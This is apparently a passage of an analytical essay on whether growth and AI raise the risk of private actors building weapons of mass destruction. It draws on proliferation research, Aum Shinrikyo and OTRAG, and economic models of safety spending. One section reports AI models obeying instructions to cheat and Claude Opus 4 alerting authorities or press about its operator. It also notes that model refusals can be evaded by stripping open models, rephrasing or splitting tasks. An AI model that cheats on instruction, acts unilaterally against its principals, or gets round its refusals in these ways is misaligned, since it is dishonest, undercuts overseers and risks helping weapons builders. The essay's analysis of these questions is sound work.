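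### States that could build a bomb and have not

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that far more states could succeed than Hymans's record suggests. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help. He bases this on how twenty countries developed the centrifuge and on once-secret American and British government studies. According to a passage from the article quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a plant able to supply one bomb a year could cost as little as 20 million dollars in 2014.

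That is one fifteen-hundredth of 30 billion, and 2 per cent of the poorest billionaire's fortune. But it covers only the plant, and presumably assumes builders who already know what they are doing. It leaves out failed attempts, the weapon itself and the cost of hiding from the police. Like the price of sequencing one more genome, it is the cost after somebody has learned how to do it. It therefore does not establish that thousands of people could have afforded a bomb for years, or that something other than money was stopping them.

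Kemp's evidence about restraint is stronger than his evidence about price. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently and that most, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of a weapon. He thinks they were content to know they could build one if necessary, and that they valued good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a bomb they didn't urgently need. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also argues that people overstate the link between civilian reactors and weapons, even though a civilian program does add to a country's technical capacity.

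Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. Kemp concedes that a state must know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Hymans thinks that most leaders shy away from the decision to build a bomb. They also consider different states, since Kemp asks which ones could build a bomb and Hymans asks how the ones that tried fared. If well-run countries with allies and trade to lose mostly chose not to try after 1970, the states that did try would be disproportionately isolated and badly governed. Their failures would then be weak evidence of how quickly Germany or Japan could build a bomb.

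This selection also limits how far the record applies to private actors. Many states with the money and the skill held back for political reasons. Some of those reasons also apply to companies, which depend on customers, banks and export licences, but those reasons would not restrain a movement that rejected the existing order and wanted nothing from it. Such a group's success would depend on finding enough competent people to do the work.

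### Money and organisation as separate demands

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that two things largely determine how far a military innovation spreads once others know about it. One is its financial intensity, meaning how much money it takes to adopt. The other is organisational capital, meaning how well an adopter can change the way it works to use the innovation. Strategic Studies Quarterly describes this adoption-capacity theory in its review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

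Aircraft carriers demand a lot of money and organisational change. Few navies have adopted carrier warfare, and most countries prefer to counter carriers with submarines and missiles. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz uses this requirement to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while older, successful organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF object that he judges a group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better measure.

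Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as expensive but organisationally easy. If he is right, they are the kind of weapon that growth should spread, because growth eases the financial constraint but not the organisational one. He expects the financial barrier to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. He also notes that a state can pay for a nuclear program gradually, whereas a half-built aircraft carrier is useless. A program costing 1.5 billion dollars over thirty years requires 50 million a year, so an actor with a modest income could afford it by going slowly, provided nobody stopped the program in the meantime.

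This seems to contradict Hymans, for whom organisation is the hard part, but some of the conflict arises because the two use "organisation" differently. Horowitz mostly means the changes an armed force must make to use a weapon, and even a crude nuclear weapon gives its owner great power without much change. Hymans means the organisation of the project that makes the first weapon. His sense is the relevant one for an actor who has no weapon yet, and the programs of Iraq and Libya support him. Horowitz's account works better for the 1940s, when only a few economies could have borne the cost of the American program.

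### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have also looked for an effect of wealth in data from many countries. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) distinguished three stages on the way to a weapon and estimated a country's chance of moving to the next stage in a given year. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's protection, and weak integration into the world economy.

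In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) examined separately which states start a program and which end up with a weapon. Technological capability and security worries helped to explain which states started programs, while economic capability helped to explain which had weapons. This gives the third premise some support, because it suggests that richer economies are better able to complete a program. It is hard to reconcile with Hymans's finding that the states that failed had higher incomes, although Hymans compares income per person, and a large economy can be poor by that measure.

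Later work has undermined confidence in all such results. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of programs are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether other dates would change their findings. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that there are so few cases that adding or recoding a handful of events can change the conclusion.

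The political scientist Mark Bell ran the most thorough check in 2016, on 31 variables that earlier studies had used. He tried each variable in many combinations with the others, and tested whether models built on some of the cases could predict the rest. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) sums up his result as showing that no variable consistently explains or predicts proliferation. Wealth may still have an effect that the data are too weak to reveal. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow, 2024) suggests another reason the models perform badly. Kaplow trained models on one period and tested them on others, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time. A link between income and the bomb in the 1950s may therefore be of little use in predicting proliferation in the 2030s.

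Solingen and Malnight argue that the quantitative studies also missed an important variable, the political strength of coalitions that want an open economy. In Solingen's comparisons across regions, decisions since the 1970s to abandon nuclear weapons were closely associated with decisions to embrace the world economy. If that is right, how a country grows matters as well as how much. Growth through trade makes a bomb easier to afford but gives the country's leaders more to lose from building one. Growth from automated factories at home might weaken that restraint, because a country that can make most things for itself has less to fear from sanctions.

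### Whether AI could supply what money could not

If a lack of skill and organisation has held programs back more than a lack of money, AI could matter more by supplying that skill and organisation than by making people rich. Programs depend partly on tacit knowledge. An American commission on intelligence concluded from Libya's experience that a state may be able to buy parts but not put them together and make them work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Hymans cites, went further and argued that the world could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons if the laboratories that make them declined and their practical knowledge faded.

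On that view, a system that learned mainly from text should lack the most important knowledge. Recent evidence from biology, where researchers have studied the question most closely, is mixed. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) contains questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers experts consider hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Evidently, a good deal of the know-how that people call tacit has been written down.

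A model that answers questions well may still not help someone do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are much stronger. It also tested beginners, whereas a rich actor could hire professionals, who may be better at spotting a model's errors and acting on its correct answers.

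Neither study involved industrial engineering, and no comparable public trial has measured whether AI helps people build and run an unfamiliar plant. Much of the skill this takes concerns particular machines and how they fail, which a model could learn only from data collected on site. A first-time builder of a forbidden plant would lack such data, unlike a company with thousands of similar factories.

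AI already organises some kinds of work well, as in the Bun project. But Bun had existing tests that showed when something was wrong, and badly managed weapons programs often have no reliable check. In Argentina, President Juan Perón backed Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications who promised controlled fusion. Richter announced success after four years, but he had misread his own experiment, and by then Perón had lost the support of the country's other physicists.

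A capable AI might have saved Perón from Richter by giving him a cheap second opinion, though he might not have listened. Hymans finds that foreign help speeds up well-managed programs and can even set back badly managed ones, and AI advice may work the same way. A leader who overrules scientists can also overrule a model, and current models tend to agree with the user.

Replacing most of the staff with AI and robots would be the larger change. Machines would not emigrate as Tito's engineers did, and their work would not suffer from low morale. The builder would not need the consent of professionals, or the professional spirit that Hymans thinks made the early programs succeed. AI developers train their models to refuse such work, but these safeguards are imperfect, and people who run an open model on their own computers can try to remove them.

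The protection this consent gives the world now depends on how many people a program needs. If each person who joins has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the program, one with 1,000 people has about a 0.004 per cent chance of staying secret, while one with ten people has about a 90 per cent chance.

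## What has happened when private groups had the money

The fourth premise of the growth argument is that some actors who can pay for a state-scale weapon will want one. Few private groups have both wanted such a weapon and had a great deal of money. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that killed people with the nerve gas sarin in 1994 and 1995.

### A sect with a billion dollars

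Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. In August 1989 the city government recognised it as a religion, which brought large tax breaks and made officials reluctant to investigate it. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the sect's net worth at less than $4.3 million in 1989 and more than $1 billion by March 1995. *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion.

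On the higher figure, the sect became about 230 times richer in under six years. That increase would take 184 years at 3 per cent annual growth and 21 years at 30 per cent. Aum did this largely by collecting wealth that other people already had. Followers who wanted to advance gave up their savings and houses. The sect also sold Asahara's bathwater, rented out headgear for 10,000 dollars a month, ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and took 9.2 million dollars from one community in return for leaving. A group can therefore get rich enough to afford an expensive weapon even if the economy isn't growing.

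*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Several of the sect's leaders had scientific training. Hideo Murai, a physicist who had worked at Kobe Steel, ran a science ministry that reportedly had more than 300 members. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological weapons program, had been a graduate student in virology, and the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree.

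In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about seven million dollars, and Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He had decided that if he lost, it would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction, and he soon ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. Nobody has published a full account of what the weapons cost. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* refers to millions of dollars. Even ten million would have been only 1 per cent of a billion-dollar fortune.

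The biological program failed completely and, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one outside the sect. The chemical program was more effective. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) counts 20 deaths in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway. The sect had planned to make nerve gas on an industrial scale, but its factory never reached that scale. Its nuclear effort went little further than buying land in Australia to look for uranium.

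Danzig and colleagues trace many of the failures to how Asahara ran the sect. A small circle did nearly all the sensitive work, which kept it secret but excluded people with useful skills. When something failed, no outsider could give a second opinion, and members of the circle blamed different parts of the process. Endo kept his program despite repeated failures because he ranked high in the sect, largely because of his religious standing and fundraising. Tsuchiya ranked low, and when he objected in 1994 that the sect had chosen the worse of two methods, Murai rebuked him and the sect used that method anyway. Asahara also demanded results so quickly that hasty construction caused leaks and accidents. Hymans described the same faults in the bomb programs of domineering heads of state.

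The police disrupted the programs without knowing they existed. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the sect dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. A few months before the subway attack, fear of discovery also led it to destroy nerve gas purer than the gas it used in the attack. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that in March 1995 sect members in the armed forces warned of a coming raid, and that the sect attacked the subway in response.

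In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) argues that the failure suggests mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. Danzig and colleagues put more weight on the sect's persistence, since it kept switching weapons and correcting its designs until something worked. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who took part, told them that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Both readings fit the facts. The case is strong evidence that a rich group can want mass death, and that having a billion dollars doesn't make a group competent. But it doesn't show whether such a group could complete a state-scale program, because Aum never spent anything close to what one costs.

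### A rocket company that governments shut down

OTRAG was an ordinary commercial venture, but governments stopped it. Lutz Kayser, a West German engineer, founded the company in the mid-1970s after his government stopped paying for his rocket research. The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020) describes a plan to use simple technology to launch satellites cheaply for anyone. According to CongoForum's *1975 OTRAG*, about 600 private European investors financed the company. West German tax rules made the investment attractive by letting investors write off their losses.

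The money attracted first-rate people. Kurt Debus, who had directed NASA's Kennedy Space Center, chaired OTRAG's board, and Wernher von Braun, the most famous rocket engineer of the time, advised Kayser. Both had doubts when Kayser decided to launch from Zaire, where the company leased a huge remote area. OTRAG tested three rockets there in 1977 and 1978.

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) recounts how the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany all resisted OTRAG because they feared that hostile states would get its technology. OTRAG was forced out of Zaire in 1979 and moved to Libya, which made those fears more reasonable. The Libyan military wanted the rockets, and in 1983 the government seized the company's equipment. Without the expertise of Kayser, OTRAG's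 founder, the Libyans managed only a few test launches. The company closed in 1986 without having put anything into orbit, and *The dictator's rocketeer*, an article on Kayser, attributes its failure partly to government opposition. In 1987, seven governments agreed on common limits for exports of missile technology.

The OTRAG case is partly encouraging about whether governments can control private rocket programs. Governments easily found the company because it advertised for investors and launched rockets in the open. But they needed about a decade to close it, because a firm expelled from one country could move to another. Its equipment also ended up with a government that wanted missiles, so a private program can arm a state even if its owner does not intend to.

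### Firms that work under licence

Private companies now routinely launch rockets into orbit, which OTRAG never managed. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 160 times in 2025, about half of the world's orbital launches. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An American launch company needs a federal licence and insurance against damage to others, and it must admit government observers to its launch sites and factories. Export law treats much of its technology as weaponry, so the company cannot freely hire foreigners or sell its designs abroad.

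Uranium enrichment is closer to bomb-making, and governments control it more tightly. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, the main Western supplier, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises the company under a 1970 treaty. The US government enriched uranium itself until the 1990s, then sold the business to private investors. That company went bankrupt in 2014 and now operates as Centrus.

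Governments are also paying new firms to enter the uranium enrichment business. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to subsidiaries of Centrus and the French company Orano, and to General Matter, a venture-backed start-up. Each award is close to the lower estimate of what Iraq's entire failed weapons program cost. An American enrichment plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which limits how much uranium the plant may hold and how far it may enrich it. Inspectors check the plant's material and records, staff who work with secret technology need security clearances, and the regulator examines any foreign owners.

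A firm that already runs an enrichment plant has paid for much of what it needs to build a bomb. It resembles Italy or Sweden, which developed centrifuges and stopped there. A firm might show similar restraint partly because it could lose so much. If a company worth $1 trillion sees a 10% chance that the authorities will catch it building a bomb and confiscate everything, its expected loss is $100 billion. That is several times what the Manhattan Project cost, and the company could not lawfully recover the money by selling the bomb. Aum had assets too, but Asahara taught that a world war would begin in 1997, so followers who believed him had little reason to protect property for the years after it.

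Having assets to lose does not restrain every firm. Lafarge, a French cement company, pleaded guilty in 2022 to paying Islamic State and another armed group about six million dollars to keep a plant in Syria running. It did so for profit, which suggests that a firm might be far more willing to help somebody else's weapons program than to start its own. Secrets can also leak from a law-abiding firm. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the 1970s and took the designs to Pakistan.

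### From many who could pay to one who would

Bostrom argues that among enough capable actors there will be some from the apocalyptic residual. Being able to pay is only the first requirement, so the expected number of completed programs is better written as

E = N × p × c × s

where N is the number of actors who can pay, p is the share of them who want such a weapon, c is the share of those who can assemble people to build it, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. The main objections to the statistical argument say that p or c is very small among the rich.

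The record of billionaires gives a rough upper limit on p. Forbes has listed them since 1987, and its lists add up to roughly 40,000 person-years. As far as anyone knows, none of these people has tried to build a weapon of mass destruction, so the rate is probably below about one attempt per 13,000 person-years (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). That rate would mean at most one attempt every 60 years or so if 210 people could pay, as in the earlier example where every large fortune grew tenfold, but it would allow up to 75 attempts a year if a million people could. The record is therefore reassuring about a few hundred capable actors, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a million, who might also differ from today's billionaires.

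Japan had recognised about 200,000 religious groups under its 1947 law by the time of the subway attack, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and Aum is the only one known to have made such weapons. Few of the others can have had anything like Aum's money, so the share among rich sects could be much higher than one in 200,000.

Rich people are plausibly less likely to commit extreme violence, because they have more to lose and more influence over the world as it is. The available studies cannot confirm this, because their samples consist of ordinary militants rather than people who could pay for a state-scale program. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found in 2003 that Hezbollah fighters who had died were somewhat less poor and better educated than other Lebanese. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that nearly half of the university-educated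 Islamist militants they studied had trained as engineers. Given these findings, it is hard to treat poverty or ignorance as the cause of terrorism.

Individual cases also show that great wealth does not rule out mass killing. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug trafficker, was on the first Forbes list of the world's billionaires. Two years later his cartel bombed an airliner, killing 110 people, in an attempt to kill a politician who was not on board. Osama bin Laden came from a very rich family. Both men chose cheap methods. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda about half a million dollars. People who can do so much damage for that sum may see no need for an expensive weapon.

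Aum's leaders gave up better options to join the sect, which counts against another objection, that anyone able to run a large technical project usually has something better to do. Fumihiro Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month, and Kiyohide Hayakawa, an engineer who became the sect's construction minister, turned down an offer from a well-known Tokyo company. They wanted spiritual meaning, which their careers had not given them. Tsuchiya reportedly joined because the sect had better laboratories than his university. The objection is stronger if it means only that few such people will join. Aum attracted a handful of capable scientists but never enough of the right kind, and it failed to hire a Russian chemical engineer to rescue its factory.

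The share of people who want destruction can also change. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. Its main evidence is a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist brutalised during the Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth, with help from an American billionaire. Aum, a real case, fits this proposal only partly, because it arose in a democracy, although life inside the sect was close to totalitarian. When Nakagawa became depressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with videos of sermons playing around the clock.

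Motives also affect how well threats work. *Terrorist Motivations, Extreme Violence, and the Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Gomez, 2006) contrasts al-Qaeda, which chose violence as a strategy, with Aum, which followed the psychology of its leader. Gomez expects strategic groups to be more predictable and to respond more rationally. Their predictability is only partly reassuring, because strategic groups have still sought weapons of mass destruction.

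If capable actors imitate one another, as Bostrom expects, the first attack should lead to more. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that experts disagreed after 1995 about whether Aum would inspire other groups. In the three decades since, the closest successor has been Islamic State, which made and used mustard gas while it governed territory in Iraq and Syria. The other well-known case, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, did not require a fortune, because the sender, the FBI concluded, was a government scientist. So far, imitation has been much weaker than the pessimists feared, but Aum's poor results may have discouraged imitators, and a successful attack might have a different effect.

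### Workers who do not refuse

The more people a project needs, the more likely it is that somebody will refuse or inform, but this check mostly failed in Aum. In early 1989 a member who had seen the sect cover up an accidental death wanted to leave, and Asahara had him strangled. Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that each would watch the others, and those who took part could no longer leave without risking prison. About a dozen insiders carried out the attacks. Roughly a hundred members helped to build and run the chemical factory, many of them probably without knowing its purpose. If each of those hundred had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the secret, as in the earlier example, it would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and the chance was surely higher in a sect that punished doubt.

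One insider, Kazuaki Okazaki, did inform on the sect. He was one of the lawyer's killers, and he fled in 1990 with $1.5 million of the sect's money. He anonymously sent a map showing where the killers had buried the lawyer's baby son, but the police searched and found nothing. According to Danzig and colleagues, he then bargained with Asahara for a share of the money in return for his silence.

The way Aum secured this obedience also made it incompetent. Its hierarchy kept people from correcting mistakes as well as from refusing orders, and keeping the circle small excluded people with expertise. AI workers could give a leader both skill and obedience without telling anyone else the secret.

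Some experiments suggest that AI models are more willing than people to follow bad instructions. In a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, AI models reporting die rolls on someone else's behalf were more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat as much as possible. The stakes were small sums of money, and the models cheated less when explicitly forbidden to. Developers train their models much harder against helping with weapons than against misreporting die rolls. A model might also report the group using it. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by the company it was working for.

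Even a model that usually refuses is a weaker check than a large human staff, because employees decide partly independently, while copies of one model are likely to respond the same way. An employee who refuses and leaves still knows about the project, but a model running on the builder's own computers can be restarted and asked again in different words, with no memory of the first request. The builder can also split the work into harmless-looking tasks, as Aum did with its ordinary members. A developer that hosts the model may still notice the pattern, so this check depends heavily on whether builders can get capable models that nobody else monitors.

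AI could increase the number of programs as much as decades of economic growth would, by letting more would-be builders find enough willing people. Suppose that one in a hundred can do so now, and that AI raises this to one in two. The expected number of programs would rise fiftyfold. For wealth alone to have the same effect, every large fortune would have to grow about thirtyfold (with a Pareto exponent of 1.15), which takes 13 years at 30 per cent a year or 115 years at 3 per cent. The one-in-a-hundred and one-in-two shares are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

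AI workers would not replace the people outside a project who might notice it, such as suppliers, customs officers and neighbours. In 1993 Australian customs officers seized chemicals from visiting Aum members, and a court fined Endo and Nakagawa. That year people living near one of the sect's buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

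## Whether richer societies spend more on safety

Several economic models imply that as people grow richer, their governments gain both more money and a stronger wish to prevent attacks. A government with more of both might have tested the samples from Aum's building in time. If the models are right, the growth argument may fail at its fifth premise, that protection will not improve fast enough to cancel the added danger.

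### Why survival becomes worth more

An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) explains why rich people should care more about safety. Each further purchase adds less to their lives, while an extra day of life lets them enjoy everything they can already afford. For example, someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack gains little from having it for breakfast too.

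Jones writes a person's well-being in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly further consumption loses its appeal. The constant ū makes life better than death, which counts as zero. If γ is above 1, ū is also a ceiling that no amount of consumption can take well-being past.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life for an average American at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, a year's well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Doubling consumption raises well-being to 6.5, and even unlimited consumption could add only 17 per cent to today's level, while death would take away all of it.

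As a multiple of a year's consumption, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = ū c^(γ − 1) + 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 2, v rises from 6 to 13 when consumption doubles. A person who consumes $40,000 a year would value a year of life at $240,000, while a person who consumes $80,000 would value it at about $1 million. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, and v rises only to 6.7. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, v does not rise with consumption.

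Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, builds a theory of economic growth on this. The simplest model, which Jones (2013) sets out in a later draft, is a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research that will probably raise consumption by a fraction g but has a small chance π of killing everyone. The research is worth the risk if

g > v(c) × π / (1 − π)

If g is 2 per cent and v is 6, people should accept a risk of up to about one in 300. If they become ten times richer and γ is 2, v rises to 69 and they should accept only one in 3,500, so at some point they are rich enough to stop taking the risk.

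In Jones's fuller model, researchers can also look for ideas that save lives. Nearly all workers and scientists eventually move into life-saving work if γ is greater than 1 + β, where β measures how strongly such work lowers mortality. The threshold is above 1 because safety spending lowers the remaining risk. There is then less risk for further spending to remove, so the value of life has to rise fast enough to compensate. Consumption growth might then slow from 4 per cent a year to 1 per cent, because people prefer to use their resources to save lives.

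It is unclear whether γ is high enough. The economist Raj Chetty inferred an average of about 1 from 33 studies of how people's working hours respond to pay. γ can also be inferred from estimates of the value of life, because Jones's formula implies that, at today's American consumption, a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by γ + 1/6 per cent. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found that the value of life rose by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent of income growth in the United States between 1940 and 1980, which would put γ at about 1.3 to 1.5. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman found about 1 per cent when they compared countries outside the United States, which would put γ at about 0.8. Richer people certainly spend more on safety, but it is less certain that they spend a larger share of their income on it.

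### A danger that rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, extended Jones's theory to catastrophes that would end civilization. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the hazard rate, meaning the yearly chance of such a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β)

C is the world's total consumption, and H is its total output of safety goods, such as protective equipment for laboratories and locks that prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, the exponent β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and δ̄ is a constant.

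Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that ε is 2 and β is 1, and that an economy producing 99 units of consumption and 1 unit of safety grows tenfold. If it keeps the same proportions, consumption and safety both grow tenfold, so the hazard rises by a factor of 10² / 10, or ten. If it instead raises the safety share from 1 to 10 per cent, safety grows a hundredfold and the hazard falls by 17 per cent, even though consumption still grows about ninefold.

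Aschenbrenner's society makes this shift because the value of life rises. If its decision-makers choose the best allocation, the ratio of workers who make safety goods to workers who make consumption goods is

βδṽ / (1 − εδṽ)

where ṽ is the value of the future, discounted for impatience, as a multiple of a year's consumption. With the same exponents, a hazard of 0.1 per cent and a ṽ of 100, about 11 per cent of workers make safety goods. If ṽ doubles, 25 per cent do. Scientists move in the same direction, so safety technology also starts to improve faster than consumption technology.

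With moderate parameters, the hazard rises while people are poor enough to want consumption more than safety, and then falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be near the top of the curve, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. The result doesn't depend on concern for distant generations, because the model assumes that decision-makers are selfish and impatient.

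Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced this with a simpler model. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses to consume a fraction x of it. The rest is what they give up for safety, either as spending or by forgoing risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

so better technology raises the hazard and greater sacrifice lowers it. At first the best choice is to sacrifice nothing. Once A is high enough, x starts to fall, and it falls fast enough to bring the hazard down too.

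In their example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is about 0.02 per cent a year in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and 0.1 per cent now. It peaks at just under 0.2 per cent in about 25 years. From today, civilization has a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself. But in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year, although 2 per cent is possible.

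The chance of long-term survival is above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. The table shows several cases in which it does not fall fast enough, using the example's other parameters.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| β is no greater than α | Holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety does not lower the hazard |
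| γ is 0.5 | The hazard settles at 0.5 per cent a year |
| γ is 1 | The hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that a society that has lasted many centuries has only an even chance of lasting as long again |
| Technology stops improving today | The hazard stays at about 0.1 per cent a year, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not within about 700 years |
| Technology keeps improving, but no faster than the fifth power of time | The hazard falls too slowly for total risk to stay finite |

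The dependence on γ is a concern. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate and cite Chetty, among others, for a value above 1. But with Chetty's own average, the society in their model would eventually destroy itself, however sensibly it behaved.

### Why faster growth could lower total risk

Suppose a society faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction each year until it is rich enough to protect itself. If that takes 100 years, its chance of surviving that long is 37 per cent. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 50 years, the chance is 61 per cent. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent, the chance would still be 47 per cent.

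In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, permanently doubling the growth rate at least halves the total risk, because society spends half as long at each level of technology. The chance of survival rises from 65 per cent to at least 81 per cent. A single leap of ten years' progress raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. The prospect of faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which justifies larger sacrifices for safety now. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner draws the bold conclusion that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

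*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the same models also show societies caring more about safety and less about growth as they get richer, which suggests giving safety more weight today. Its narrower point about acceleration is that a society that would spend heavily on safety if it were richer may do well to get rich sooner.

Faster growth no longer lowers total risk if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them afterwards. If each technology carries a fixed risk when first tried, developing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If trying many at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk, unless safety measures cover all of them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest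 total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, adds that this rate can be finite, so growth can also be too fast. The newsletter nevertheless tells its readers that they can outrun risk.

For growth to make a society safer, it also has to speed up protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety policies improve at their own pace, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, faster technological progress can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one, so that a society that might have survived is sure to perish. Explosive growth driven by AI could resemble this case. Automated factories might multiply the output available to a weapons builder within a few years, while parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations kept working at human speed.

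### How much safety is worth, and how much people buy

*The A.I. Dilemma* considers an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If γ is 1, people should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not use it at all. But Jones finds that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

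Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a selfish society should pay to make AI safer. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars. That is more than yearly American output per person, which is 85,000 dollars. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent and Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output.

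In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. In ten million simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

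These percentages appear to be far too high. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about 134,000 dollars per person. According to Jones, it would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth only 33,000 dollars per person if a life is valued at 10 million dollars. The model seems to include only one year's worth of the consumption that people would give up over the ten years. With the full cost included, the baseline case justifies no spending at all, because spending a year's output would cost 85,000 dollars per person and remove a risk worth about 25,000.

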